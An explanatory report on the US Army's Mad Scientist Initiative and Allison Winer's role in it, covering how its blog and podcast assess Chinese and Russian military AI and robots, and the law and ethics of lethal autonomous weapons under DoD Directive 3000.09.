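# Chinese and Russian military AI in the US Army's Mad Scientist work and Allison Winer's part in it

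## The Mad Scientist Initiative and Allison Winer's role

The Mad Scientist Initiative is a small US Army team that gathers outside expertise on how war may change. It holds conferences, publishes a blog called Mad Scientist Laboratory and produces an interview podcast, The Convergence. Much of this material covers how China and Russia may use artificial intelligence (AI) in war, what law and ethics require of weapons that pick their own targets, and why the US Army should adopt AI. Allison Winer was the initiative's deputy director in 2018 and led its outreach to experts.

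The team studies the operational environment, the Army's term for the conditions in which it expects to fight, including adversaries and technology. Its director, the retired intelligence officer Lee Grubbs, said in GovCIO Media's early 2018 profile *Who Are the Army's Mad Scientists?* that the team was interested in the period from 2030 to 2050. A first version of the programme ran from 2000 to 2010 and ended because of the continual deployments to Afghanistan and Iraq. The US Army Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) relaunched it in 2015, after the command had begun to look further ahead again. By 2018 the team had five members, a mix of civil servants and contractors. Grubbs described them as "connective tissue" for a much larger network of people outside the Army.

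The initiative belonged to TRADOC's intelligence staff, the G-2. The G-2's *Insights from 2015 Mad Scientist Conferences* presents the events as part of the staff's continuous study of the operational environment. An intelligence staff starts from what an adversary might do, which helps explain the tone of much of the material. One 2015 finding was that American technological supremacy is "fleeting and costly" and that near-peer competitors would close the gap quickly.

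In 2019 the initiative sat within both TRADOC and Army Futures Command, the headquarters for modernisation. The Army later merged the two into the Transformation and Training Command (T2COM), according to War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal. The U.S. Army's *Year in Review* dates the new command's activation to 2 October 2025. The initiative continued after the merger. A recorded talk from June 2026, Santaspirt's *Army Mad Scientist Speaker Series featuring Ms. Clara Kaluderovic*, carries the label of the T2COM intelligence staff, and the blog, now at a T2COM address, reached its 595th numbered post in October 2026.

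### From a call for ideas to a briefing

*The Mad Scientist Initiative* (2016), a paper from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), argued that the Army needs unfamiliar partners to overcome "blind spots and groupthink" and to consider improbable events that would have major consequences. Matt Santaspirt, then an intelligence representative of Army Futures Command, likewise told the Army News Service that the Army "only knows what it knows" and "always talks to itself" (Suits, 2019, *Mad Scientist initiative helps illustrate 'realm of the possible'*).

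Work on a topic often begins with a public call for ideas. Small Wars Journal's *A Soldier's Letter Home* reproduces the prompts from one such call, about future Army bases. The prompts included imagining a day in the life of a garrison commander in 2050 and explaining how bases would fight through cyber attacks and information warfare. Contributors were not paid, but they got a chance to present at later events and to "influence how the future Army will fight".

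A conference follows, usually with a university or research institute as co-host. The team chooses whom to invite, but the talks are unclassified and anyone can watch the live stream. In 2018 the team invited about 125 people to a typical event, and another 500 joined online. According to MilitarySpot's *Carderock's Mad Scientist 2016 tells Army culture affects future*, anyone the team officially asks to speak becomes a "mad scientist". The title therefore doesn't indicate a person's standing in their field. One such speaker, a panelist named Jensen, attributed his invitation to his work on innovation and to being "innovation buddies" with the woman who organised the events, whom the article does not name. The blog and podcast still use the title, and their hosts introduce guests as a "proclaimed Mad Scientist".

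The team then publishes its main takeaways from the event. Suits describes a 2019 conference in Austin on disruptive technology, after which the team posted them on the blog within a week. One was a need to set "left and right boundaries" for AI and autonomy. Finally, the team presents its findings to senior Army leaders. The 2015 paper also describes a more formal route, in which findings fed into the documents that set out the Army's future concepts and capabilities, and into the annual advice on science and technology spending that TRADOC's commanding general had to give.

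In 2017 the Army asked the Mad Scientist team how its installations would support a conflict between 2030 and 2050. The team used smart cities as an analogy, held a conference for engineers, security experts and officials, and put out a call for ideas. It planned a second conference for June 2018 at Georgia Tech. Grubbs expected the year's work to produce a framework for investing in bases, along with pilot projects to test it.

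The initiative's influence is hard to judge. The U.S. Army (2018) credited the three conferences of 2017 with helping to develop its Robotics and Autonomy Strategy and its concept of Multi-Domain Battle, meaning combat across land, air, sea, space and cyberspace at once. AUSA's paper has a table of similar claims for 2015 and 2016, which TRADOC supplied. The Army and its supporters wrote these accounts of their own programme, and the verb they usually use is "informed". None of the accounts identifies a decision that a conference changed.

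The forecasts are no easier to check. At a 2017 event with NASA's Langley Research Center, participants concluded that the next fight would be "electrons versus electrons" and the one after it "algorithm versus algorithm". The Army's summary gives no date or probability. Santaspirt told Suits that the team offers a range of possibilities, does not claim to predict, and aims "to be less wrong than our adversary". That aim is reasonable for an exercise meant to loosen assumptions, but it leaves little that anyone could later judge right or wrong.

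The 2017 conferences also treated robotics, AI and autonomy as a single theme, and much of the later material depends on what "autonomy" means. An autonomous system works out how to reach a goal in conditions its designers did not fully specify, unlike an automated system, which follows fixed rules and gives the same response to the same input.

### Winer's documented part

The earliest known records of Winer's work concern a science fiction contest. In November 2016 the Mad Scientist Initiative invited stories about warfare in 2030 to 2050, and an announcement in Small Wars Journal named Winer as the contact. In its *Mad Scientist Writing Competition Flyer*, the initiative told entrants to send submissions to her and asked for ideas that were "unorthodox and outside of what the Army is already considering". The winner would present at the 2017 conference, and the Army would turn the entry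 into a short video.

Winer and a colleague, Luke Shabro, wrote about the results in the executive summary in *U.S. Army TRADOC Mad Scientist Sci-Fi Stories* (Shabro and Winer, 2017), the only known text that names her as an author. They defend the contest by arguing that science fiction has often anticipated real technology, citing smart devices and video calls, which appeared in popular films first. These examples show that the genre sometimes gets things right, but not how often, which a planner would want to know.

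By the time of the GovCIO profile, Winer was the initiative's deputy director and led its engagement, linking the Army with outside experts, communities and events. "With intention, we build the audience from the ground up," she said in the profile, adding that the team includes people who "actually work in the field" alongside senior officers, executives and academics. She called the result "a big melting pot of everybody that needs to hear it".

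Suits's article of 17 May 2019, the last known dated account of Winer's role, lists her as deputy director of engagement. Winer explained that the team uses the blog and social media to poll an audience or start a conversation about Army topics. She also returned to fiction, which she described as "a kind of forecasting to see what possible futures might look like", and recommended the method to business leaders. She said the whole effort aimed to make the most of the Army's limited resources and help soldiers fight and win in a future operational environment.

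None of these statements is about China, Russia or weapons. The 2019 article lists conclusions about AI from the Austin conference, but Suits attributes them to the conference, not to Winer. She has made no known later public statements on AI or either country.

No known source gives the date Winer left the job. The first episode of the podcast The Convergence, *Sean McFate* (2020), appeared on 15 January 2020, eight months after Suits's article, so there is no documented link between her and any of its interviews. In a March 2025 episode, Santaspirt introduces himself as the initiative's deputy director. That does not date her departure, because "deputy director of engagement" may have been one of several deputy posts. Her work in 2018 and 2019 shows that she helped bring people into the discussion, but it is not evidence that she agreed with what they said, then or later.

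### What kind of source the blog and podcast are

The Mad Scientist Initiative's blog describes itself as "a marketplace of ideas about the future of our society, work, and conflict", as quoted by a contributor to the initiative's articles page. It publishes posts by both staff and guests, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other. Three posts from September and October 2026 appear under Kunal Chauhan's name, though other people wrote them. James Giordano and Elise Annett wrote *The Evolution of the Loop* (2026), on AI and military command. Stefan Banach, a retired colonel, wrote *Non-Kinetic Warfare and a Way Ahead* (2026). Dorsel Boyer wrote *Sabotage as a Service* (2026). The editors call him a "guest blogger", although he is an analyst on the same T2COM intelligence staff that runs the initiative. The real author's name and any affiliation appear in the editor's note.

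Most posts open with such a note, which summarises the argument and tends to recommend it. In the note on Banach's post, the editors promise "incisive analysis" of "existential implications" for American national security. Banach asserts that the United States has been in a global "Non-Kinetic War" since the Second World War, and he counts foreign purchases of land near defence sites among the attacks. He cites no source for either claim. He also calls the Chinese colonels Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui "Liang and Xiangsui", mistaking their given names for surnames, which a China specialist would probably have caught. Boyer's post on Russian sabotage, by contrast, links to research institutes and press reports throughout. The editors introduce both men with similar warmth, so the notes are a poor guide to how well an author has supported his argument.

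A note can also shift a post's emphasis. The one introducing Giordano and Annett is more reassuring than their post, because the editors stress that a commander's intent and moral accountability will "remain firmly in human hands". Giordano and Annett want that outcome, but they also warn that AI can shrink the time between detecting a target and acting on it until meaningful human intervention becomes "increasingly difficult".

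Podcast guests get similar latitude. The Convergence is meant, according to its producers, to air divergent viewpoints and challenge assumptions, and the March 2025 episode does so. The guest, Billy Barry of the Army War College, had built a wargame about a Chinese attack on Taiwan that ran on ChatGPT, but he told an Army audience, "I don't see a Gen AI solution for anything." He also claimed that generative AI forgets what it has read after "11 or 20 words". That is wrong by a factor of at least hundreds for the GPT-4 models of the time, but Santaspirt, who was hosting, did not challenge it. The published transcript also needs some care, since it misspells Santaspirt's surname as "Sanisper".

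None of this commits the Army to a position. The blog's menu links to a disclaimer, and Santaspirt reads one aloud on the podcast, saying that the views expressed do not necessarily reflect those of the Defense Department, the Army or its commands. Barry added his own disclaimer and said he had built the game at night and on vacation. TRADOC's official assessments have a different standing. *The Operational Environment and the Changing Character of Future Warfare*, for example, drew on papers and ideas from the initiative's experts, but TRADOC published it as its own view. A guest post is good evidence that an idea was circulating among people who advise the Army, but it would take an official document to show that the Army had adopted it.

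The initiative also draws on a narrower group of contributors than its phrase *Crowdsourcing the Intellect of the Nation* might suggest. Banach, Boyer and Barry were all returning contributors. The posts and episodes also refer to one another. For example, the notes to The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War*, an interview with Mark Bailey about autonomous weapons, direct listeners to a list of the initiative's earlier posts on Ukraine and on AI. If two posts give the same account of "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese military's concept of war in which AI shapes planning, command and combat, one may be repeating the other.

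## How the material assesses Chinese and Russian military AI

The Mad Scientist material presents both China and Russia as rivals investing in military AI, but the evidence for the two differs. The evidence on China is mostly what officers and scholars of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, have written about future war. Russia has sent robots and drones to Syria and Ukraine, where some failed in ways that outsiders could learn about.

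### China's idea of intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the third of three successive official PLA modernisation goals. The first, mechanization, means acquiring the basic weapons that deliver firepower. Chinese strategists regard the American carrier groups of the Second World War as the high point of mechanization, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. The second, informatization, links weapons and units through networks. Bassler and Noon (2021) explain that the PLA's model for this was the American campaign in the 1991 Gulf War. Intelligentization adds AI and automation.

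This last step could mean that AI does existing jobs faster, such as sorting through satellite images, or that it changes who or what does the fighting. The title of the blog's 199th post, *Intelligentization and a Chinese Vision of Future War*, suggests the second, more ambitious meaning. So does an article that ran in several Chinese government journals and was partly translated by the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* quotes the article's prediction that "human fighters will fade away from the first line of fighting". Machines would then fight humans or other machines, while implants and brain-machine interfaces would turn the remaining soldiers into "superman combatants". The quoted passages are predictions about future war rather than descriptions of what the PLA can do, and they contain no dates, budgets or named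 weapons.

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, has explained why a commander might accept such a future. Some PLA thinkers expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. If both sides' machines can find and attack targets in seconds, the side that waits for a person to approve each shot will tend to lose. Keeping a human in the decision then becomes a liability, and AI takes over more of command. Kania attributed this view to "certain PLA thinkers", but The National Interest dropped that qualification and announced in its headline that humans are obsolete in China's vision.

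According to Bassler and Noon, the PLA still had no agreed definition of intelligentization or formal plan for it in September 2021. One of the Chinese authors they read expected Star Wars to "become a reality". They judged the Chinese writings useful as a glimpse of the PLA's ambitions but "not authoritative".

The initiative's own account was much firmer. Army Mad Scientist's *How China Fights*, a summary of a podcast episode, said that China "has completed extensive research and development" in AI and autonomous systems. It called China the United States' "most technologically sophisticated adversary" and predicted that the PLA would bring machines into military decision-making. "Completed" is a questionable word for research in a field that changes every few months, and the summary names no system or test to support the claim.

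Kania is not an independent check on the initiative's account, because she was a guest on The Convergence episode *How China Fights* and TRADOC had named her an official "Mad Scientist". The latter is noted in a biography published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

### Could China leapfrog the United States?

Many Chinese theorists see intelligentization as a rare chance for what they call "leapfrog development", in which a latecomer need not match American carriers and networks one for one. For this to work, AI would have to change war so deeply that these older strengths lose much of their value. China would also have to be at least level with the United States in AI when that happened, and the PLA would have to turn the technology into weapons and staff tools that its units could use.

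Nobody can yet test the first condition. The second came up on 7 June 2019, when Kania testified before the commission alongside Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI. Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019) quotes Ding's complaint that China "has been hyped as an AI superpower". *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that Ding told the commissioners the United States had the advantage in foundational AI, while China had done comparatively well at putting AI to use in business. China's success in business gives the leapfrog argument some support, because a country can gain a great deal from technology that others invented if it applies it quickly. But a business can try out new software in everyday use, and an army at peace has no equivalent. Ding's assessment is also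 seven years old, too old to show which country leads in AI now.

In an interview, Kania described the PLA's near-term uses of AI as "pragmatic", according to GlobalNET's *China's Military Bet on Future*. Minnich (2025), in *China's Military Bet on the Future*, dates the interview to 16 July 2025. AI helps the PLA process large volumes of intelligence, which speeds up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Some systems already analyse data where it is collected. The PLA was still testing tools that help staff to plan operations, pair targets with weapons and suggest courses of action.

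In nearly all of these examples, AI does an existing job faster. Some of the evidence is thin because it includes Chinese firms' advertising. The leapfrog claim accurately describes what PLA theorists hope for, but little evidence so far supports it as a forecast, although secrecy could be hiding progress as well as failure.

### How the war in Ukraine changed Chinese doctrine

An April 2026 episode of The Convergence, *No Winning Without Fighting*, describes how the PLA revised a different concept, hybrid warfare, which combines armed force with political, economic and informational pressure. The guest was Howard Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND and co-author of a 2025 RAND report on what China learned from the war. Wang studies which Chinese publications carry guidance from the Communist Party's leaders and uses them to trace changes in strategy.

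In the 2010s PLA writers admired Russia's seizure of Crimea with a force they reckoned was only 20% military. In 2021 the PLA's newspaper published a definition of hybrid warfare that gave regular troops only a supporting role, such as holding exercises near another country's border. The attraction was that China might prevail over the "strong enemy", the PLA's euphemism for the United States, without risking nuclear war or economic ruin.

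The approach failed when Russia invaded Ukraine. PLA analysts concluded that Russia had expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse under cyber attacks and threats, and that its first waves of troops were too weak for a real fight. By 2023, Chinese military texts listed amphibious landings and urban combat among the tasks of a hybrid war. Wang said the army's role in 2021 was to support the non-military tools, but two years later those tools were meant to make the army more effective. Professors at a PLA academy now warn officers that winning without fighting is "a low probability event" and that they should prepare for heavy casualties.

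AI comes up only in connection with deepfakes, meaning forged audio or video. PLA writers often list breaking down an enemy's command system as an aim, but Wang has found little published detail on how they would do it. He speculated that the PLA could impersonate a senior American officer to issue false orders. Even if nobody obeyed them, he suggested, stopping to check would slow commanders' decisions and give the PLA decision advantage, the ability to understand a situation and act on it faster than an opponent.

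The history of hybrid warfare is still relevant to intelligentized warfare, which is also supposed to win by new means. Another country's war discredited the PLA's 2021 version of hybrid warfare after about a year. No war has yet tested the PLA's ideas about AI in the same way, and they may prove just as provisional.

Wang also gave an example of how far military writing can differ from real capability. Several Chinese authors cite a 2020 PLA simulation in which Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, intercepted all 350 intercontinental missiles. Wang doubted that Starlink could do this and linked the claim to the worst-case thinking that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has demanded of the PLA. The intern who co-hosted the episode joked that the United States should perhaps invest in the capabilities that China thinks it has. American readers who take PLA futurists literally could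 likewise overestimate China's capabilities.

Even an accurate reading of PLA doctrine would not be enough to predict what China will do. Wang called the military's analysis "one input" among many in Xi's decisions and said Xi may not share its gloomier conclusions.

### Russia's plans and the trial in Syria

Most of the initiative's known material on Russian robots comes from Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the US research organisation CNA. The notes to The Convergence's *How Russia Fights 2.0* (2022) list three of his blog posts, including *Autonomous Robotic Systems in the Russian Ground Forces*. At a 2020 Center for a New American Security event, recorded in *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI*, Bendett said the Russian effort was based on a classified programme that the defence ministry drew up in 2014 to develop military robots through 2025. The programme covered unmanned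 air, ground and sea vehicles.

According to *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018), drones did well in Syria, where Russian forces used them mainly to observe the battlefield and flew them for more hours in that role than crewed aircraft. Most of the post, however, is about the failure of the Uran-9, a ground robot the size of a small tank, with a 30 mm cannon and machine guns. Russia took it to Syria for its first known combat trial. In April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, told a conference in Russia what had gone wrong.

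Operators were supposed to control the Uran-9 from up to three kilometres away. Among low buildings the link reached only 300 to 500 metres, which put them close to the fighting the robot was meant to keep them out of. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for as long as an hour and a half. The cannon had delays and failures, and it could fire only when the vehicle stood still. Bendett pointed out that there were signs of this last problem in an earlier promotional video, in which the Uran-9 fired its machine guns on the move but stopped to use the cannon.

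An unnamed source gave the defence publisher Jane's a contradictory account, saying the Uran-9 had shown "high performance", according to The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*. Anisimov is the better witness because he was a named official criticising his own side's equipment, and he gave figures. Still, Bendett added "if true" to Anisimov's account, and the account omits how many vehicles took part and for how many hours, so nobody can work out a failure rate.

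The trial also helps to explain Russia's interest in autonomy. A remote-controlled robot depends on a radio link that buildings or jamming can break. Anisimov warned that even with a good connection, a distant operator may struggle to understand what the cameras show and respond in time. A vehicle that could navigate and select targets on its own would need the link less. Anisimov listed low autonomy, short communication range and trouble telling friend from foe as problems for such robots worldwide. He expected unmanned systems to remain ineffective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he would use the ground robots alongside other troops against fortified positions, ideally for a single attack.

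### What followed the trial

*Major Trends in Russian Military Unmanned Systems Development for the Next Decade* (Bendett, 2020) describes much larger plans. Russia was testing a range of armed drones, including the heavy Ohotnik and the long-range Altius, all several years from possible purchase by the armed forces. The defence ministry wanted its unmanned systems to move from manual control to full autonomy, with AI directing swarms in the air, on land and at sea. Bendett doubted that this would happen soon. He wrote that Russian designers might not find the technical solution within the decade, and that pressure for quick results might produce vehicles with limited semi-autonomy. The blog's editors introduced his post by promising to show how Russia "is embracing this game changing technology!"

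The gap between tone and substance reappeared the next year. The notes to The Convergence's *How Russia Fights* (2021), published three months before the invasion of Ukraine, described Russia as a "formidable adversary" with a "combat proficient force", and as investing selectively in autonomy, robotics and AI to improve its strikes and decision-making. Bendett, one of the four guests, had told the defence news site Breaking Defense (2021) that April that all Russian ground robots and drones still worked under constant human supervision. He said people often described the Uran-9 as able to drive to a target and destroy it without help, but every public test showed an operator steering it.

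Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), which Bendett co-wrote, took a middle position. It found that Russia had successfully brought unmanned vehicles into its operations but was a long way from getting aerial and ground vehicles to work as a team. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, which comes from outside this circle, is, if anything, less favorable. It describes a military that hopes to replace soldiers with machines, where others would use machines to support them, and concludes that Russia lags behind the United States, Israel and China. RAND adds that Russian leaders might approve fully autonomous systems if these became feasible.

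The podcast also consulted Margarita Konaev, a CSET researcher and expert on Russian military innovation, for its second episode. The notes to The Convergence's *Margarita Konaev* (2020) list autonomous systems and the ethical questions they raise as topics, but don't include her conclusions about Russia. The announcement on Mad Scientist Laboratory is mostly a biography of her.

### Sanctions and the war in Ukraine

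Russia struggles partly because its advanced machines depend on imported components. CNA's *Samuel Bendett* collects press comments and articles from 2019 in which Bendett made this point repeatedly. A new Russian supercomputer for AI ran on Western technology, and a Russian robot designed partly for space used almost no Russian parts. After an export ban left the makers of one armed robot short of components, Bendett expected Russia to develop substitutes, though slowly. He also noted that Russian industry had until then obtained what it needed despite sanctions.

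This evidence suggests that sanctions raise costs and cause delays but don't reliably cut off supply. The comments all predate the much wider sanctions that followed the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so they identify a weakness but don't show how much damage those later sanctions did.

The war in Ukraine brought unmanned systems into everyday use. In *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, Bendett (2024) described drones as ubiquitous, with both sides using them to find targets, correct artillery fire, drop bombs and carry supplies. Ground robots had also become more common, delivering supplies, evacuating the wounded and taking part in assaults because the battlefield had become so dangerous for people.

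Six years after Anisimov's forecast, ground robots were doing useful work in combat zones, well before the earliest date he had given. He was still partly right, because he had proposed using them for assault, and hauling supplies is much easier for a machine than fighting alongside tanks and infantry. Bendett relied on social media and official outlets, which favour successful missions and seldom show the robots that broke down on the way.

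The war is also better evidence about robots than about AI. Bendett's article covers both remote-controlled and autonomous machines, and a robot that carries ammunition under an operator's control may use no AI. The heavy use of such machines in Ukraine therefore doesn't show that Russia has reached the autonomy its defence ministry wanted in 2020.

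## Law and ethics of lethal autonomy in two podcast interviews

Russia's defence ministry and some PLA theorists want weapons that can fight without an operator. In two episodes of The Convergence, guests discuss whether the United States may legally build such weapons and whether it should. The guests in February 2021 were Michael Meier, who reviewed all proposed new Army weapons for consistency with international law, and Shawn Steene, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. The guest in August 2025 was Mark Bailey, a department chair at the National Intelligence University, who thinks it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill.

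### What law and policy allow

In the notes to The Convergence's *The Policy and Law of Lethal Autonomy* (2021), the hosts summarize the first interview in six points but don't indicate which guest made each one. They first state that no existing law or policy specifically bans or limits autonomous weapons, though any such weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict and Pentagon directives.

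The main US policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, does not ban them or require a "human in the loop" who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed this out and added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The confusion extends to the Pentagon. In mid-2026 a defence official cited the directive to reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* and said that "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true of American practice so far, but the directive does not require it.

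The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets, but a person must select the individual target or specific group that it attacks. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not, so a drone sent to destroy any T-90 it finds would be autonomous, even though a person chose the type of target.

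Both kinds of weapon must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. A commander could exercise judgment by approving each shot, or much earlier, by deciding where and when to release a weapon and what it may attack. Other clauses narrow these options a little. For example, the weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator for more input.

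In their notes, the hosts present this looseness as a strength, because the meaning of "appropriate" can change with technology while the ethical principles stay the same. They also report that the directives are deliberately not "threat informed", so that an enemy's lower standards don't lower American ones in a "race to the bottom". But an outsider can tell little from the directives' wording alone about which weapons the Pentagon would refuse to build.

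Much therefore depends on who reviews each weapon. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first decision and its acquisition chief for the second. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons.

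### Distinction, proportionality and the weapons review

Lawyers carry out a separate review, which was Meier's part of the work. They make a preliminary assessment before development and a full one before fielding, and must check the weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The hosts' notes list three requirements. Distinction requires an attacker to tell lawful targets from civilians and aim only at lawful targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians.

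Tests can give lawyers a fair idea of whether a weapon meets the first requirement, for instance by showing how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Proportionality is much harder to assess in advance. The value of destroying a bridge depends on whether enemy troops are about to cross it, and the likely harm depends on who is nearby. If a commander weighs these things before launching an autonomous weapon, the judgment can be out of date by the time the weapon strikes, and this risk grows the longer the weapon searches for a target. The alternative is for the weapon to judge proportionality itself, which is far harder than recognising a vehicle.

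According to the notes, operators and human supervisors remain responsible under the law and US policy. The notes also say that lethal autonomous systems would at first have to perform far better than "better than human", but they don't specify what testers should measure or how well humans do on the same measure. The Pentagon might relax this standard as trust grows, and the hosts expect younger people to be more trusting. Greater trust alone wouldn't justify relaxing the standard, since people can come to trust a weapon that doesn't deserve it.

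### How the directive has changed

The interview took place under the original directive of November 2012. The only changes the Department of Defense (2012) had made since then were to organisational titles and references, in 2017. Breaking Defense reported that the January 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a set of ethical principles for AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review, and a working group to advise on the process. Experts told the outlet that the revision added no major new limits. Breaking Defense also noted that Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, had said earlier that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound.

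One of the added principles is that AI must be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle doesn't require anyone to approve the system's targets.

The 2023 version is the latest known text of the directive, but a newer one may exist. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, but no known public source shows whether the Pentagon met it.

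Congress has enacted a section on notification of waivers under the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. A 2026 Senate bill goes further. According to NOTUS, it would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from the Pentagon, and neither the Pentagon nor the bill defines it. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the Senate's rules face an uncertain path.

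Redefining autonomy might matter more than adding safeguards. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or missile, although the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. If officials review only the drone, they could approve it because it looks harmless and never examine the software that selects its targets. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover both the weapon and the software.

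### Bailey's case against machine decisions

Bailey began by asking whether a machine should ever decide if a person lives or dies, a moral question missing from the 2021 notes. On The Convergence he gave two reasons why it should not. The first, about dignity, draws on Immanuel Kant's idea that human beings are valuable in themselves and that any moral system must respect this. Bailey argued that because a machine cannot appreciate a person's humanity, it should not make the decision, even if it never makes a mistake.

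Bailey's second reason is that killing takes a psychological toll on soldiers, which he suggested "can arrest some of the more terrible aspects of war", including blatant brutality. A machine would feel no such toll and so would lack that restraint. Evidence could confirm or refute this claim about how soldiers behave, but Bailey offered an impression from his military service and from knowing veterans, and he made clear that he had not been in combat.

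Bailey did not object to every weapon that fires without a human pulling the trigger. He regarded a gun as automated if a commander aimed it at a marked zone, a "kill box", and ordered that anything inside be shot. The gun reacts to something being in the zone, and the commander has already made the moral decision. An autonomous system, by contrast, chooses for itself what ought to be a target.

The contrast shows who decided, but it is a poor guide to which weapon is safer. The gun would fire on a child or a surrendering soldier as readily as on an attacker, so its use is defensible only if the commander has good reason to think that no children or surrendering soldiers will enter the zone. A system that chooses its targets might hold its fire. Bailey also draws the line differently from the Pentagon. Under the Pentagon's directive, the gun would probably count as autonomous, unless it were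 classed as a mine, because nobody selects the individual people or vehicles it shoots.

Bailey's practical argument starts with how AI models work. A straight line fitted to data has a slope and an intercept, and a person can explain what each means. A neural network is also a function fitted to data, but it may have billions of parameters, and nobody can say what each one contributes. Engineers therefore can't always explain why the network produced a given answer. Without that explanation, they will struggle to predict what it will do in new conditions or to ensure that it acts as people intend (the alignment problem). A system that doesn't reliably act as intended is hard to control, and with a lethal weapon the results could be devastating.

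The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a system nobody can explain must also be unpredictable. People can learn to predict a system by testing it thoroughly, even if they don't understand how it works. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and monitoring after the weapon enters service. But testers can only try the situations they think of, and an enemy will look for others. The department's directive also calls for technology that relevant personnel can explain. If Bailey is right about large neural networks, a weapon that depends on one may have trouble meeting the department's existing rules, apart from any moral objection.

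### Replies to Bailey

Soldiers also commit atrocities, which weakens the argument from restraint. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. Soldiers can act out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, none of which a machine feels. But Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed at My Lai during the massacre and helped some villagers escape. A machine that follows its orders would not go on a rampage, but it would not defy a murderous commander either. Whether autonomy would reduce atrocities depends partly on whether more of them come from soldiers who lose control or from leaders who order them.

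Defenders of autonomy also argue that machines could be more precise. A robot has no life to protect, so it could wait until it was sure of a target when a frightened soldier would shoot. The White House memorandum asserts that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but offers no evidence. Precision also helps little if the information is wrong. Early in the war with Iran, NOTUS reported, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report doesn't establish that AI chose the school. Bailey called using AI to help analysts sort through data low risk as long as a human checks the results. The strike suggests that this view was too relaxed, because a mistake in data used to list targets can kill people even when a human approves the strike.

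Neither reply answers the argument from dignity. One possible answer is that an artillery shell can't appreciate human worth either, and few people condemn artillery on that ground. On this view, the important thing is that a person chose to fire the shell. The same could be true of an autonomous weapon that a commander releases against a known enemy force in a small area for a few minutes. The argument is much less convincing if the weapon roams for days and selects people the commander never knew existed.

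Lawyers reply that the law of war is largely concerned with whom an attack hits, how much civilian harm the attacker expected, what precautions were feasible and who is accountable for the result. It does not require the attacker to appreciate the victim's humanity. By that standard, an autonomous weapon that spared more civilians and had an accountable commander would be an improvement.

The two interviews bear on each other most directly on the question of responsibility. Meier and Steene explained what the rules permit, and those rules hold human operators and supervisors responsible. But blaming a commander for what a weapon does is fair only if the commander could roughly foresee it, and Bailey doubts that anyone can do so with today's AI. If he is right, someone would still be legally responsible but would have had little control over what the weapon did. Better testing could settle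 this disagreement.

Both interviews favour keeping people closely involved for now. The 2021 notes say that the Pentagon prefers semi-autonomous systems, and Bailey would start with uses where errors do little harm. The interviews differ on a future weapon that is demonstrably far better than a soldier at sparing civilians. The 2021 notes leave open the possibility that the Pentagon would field it. Bailey's moral objection, which appeals to dignity, would still rule it out, even if the weapon could have prevented civilian deaths. He did not address those deaths in the interview.

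### International rules

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of them. In August 2026 Mirjana Spoljaric, the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a legally binding instrument, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Negotiators agreed on a text in early September, before a November conference in Geneva, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

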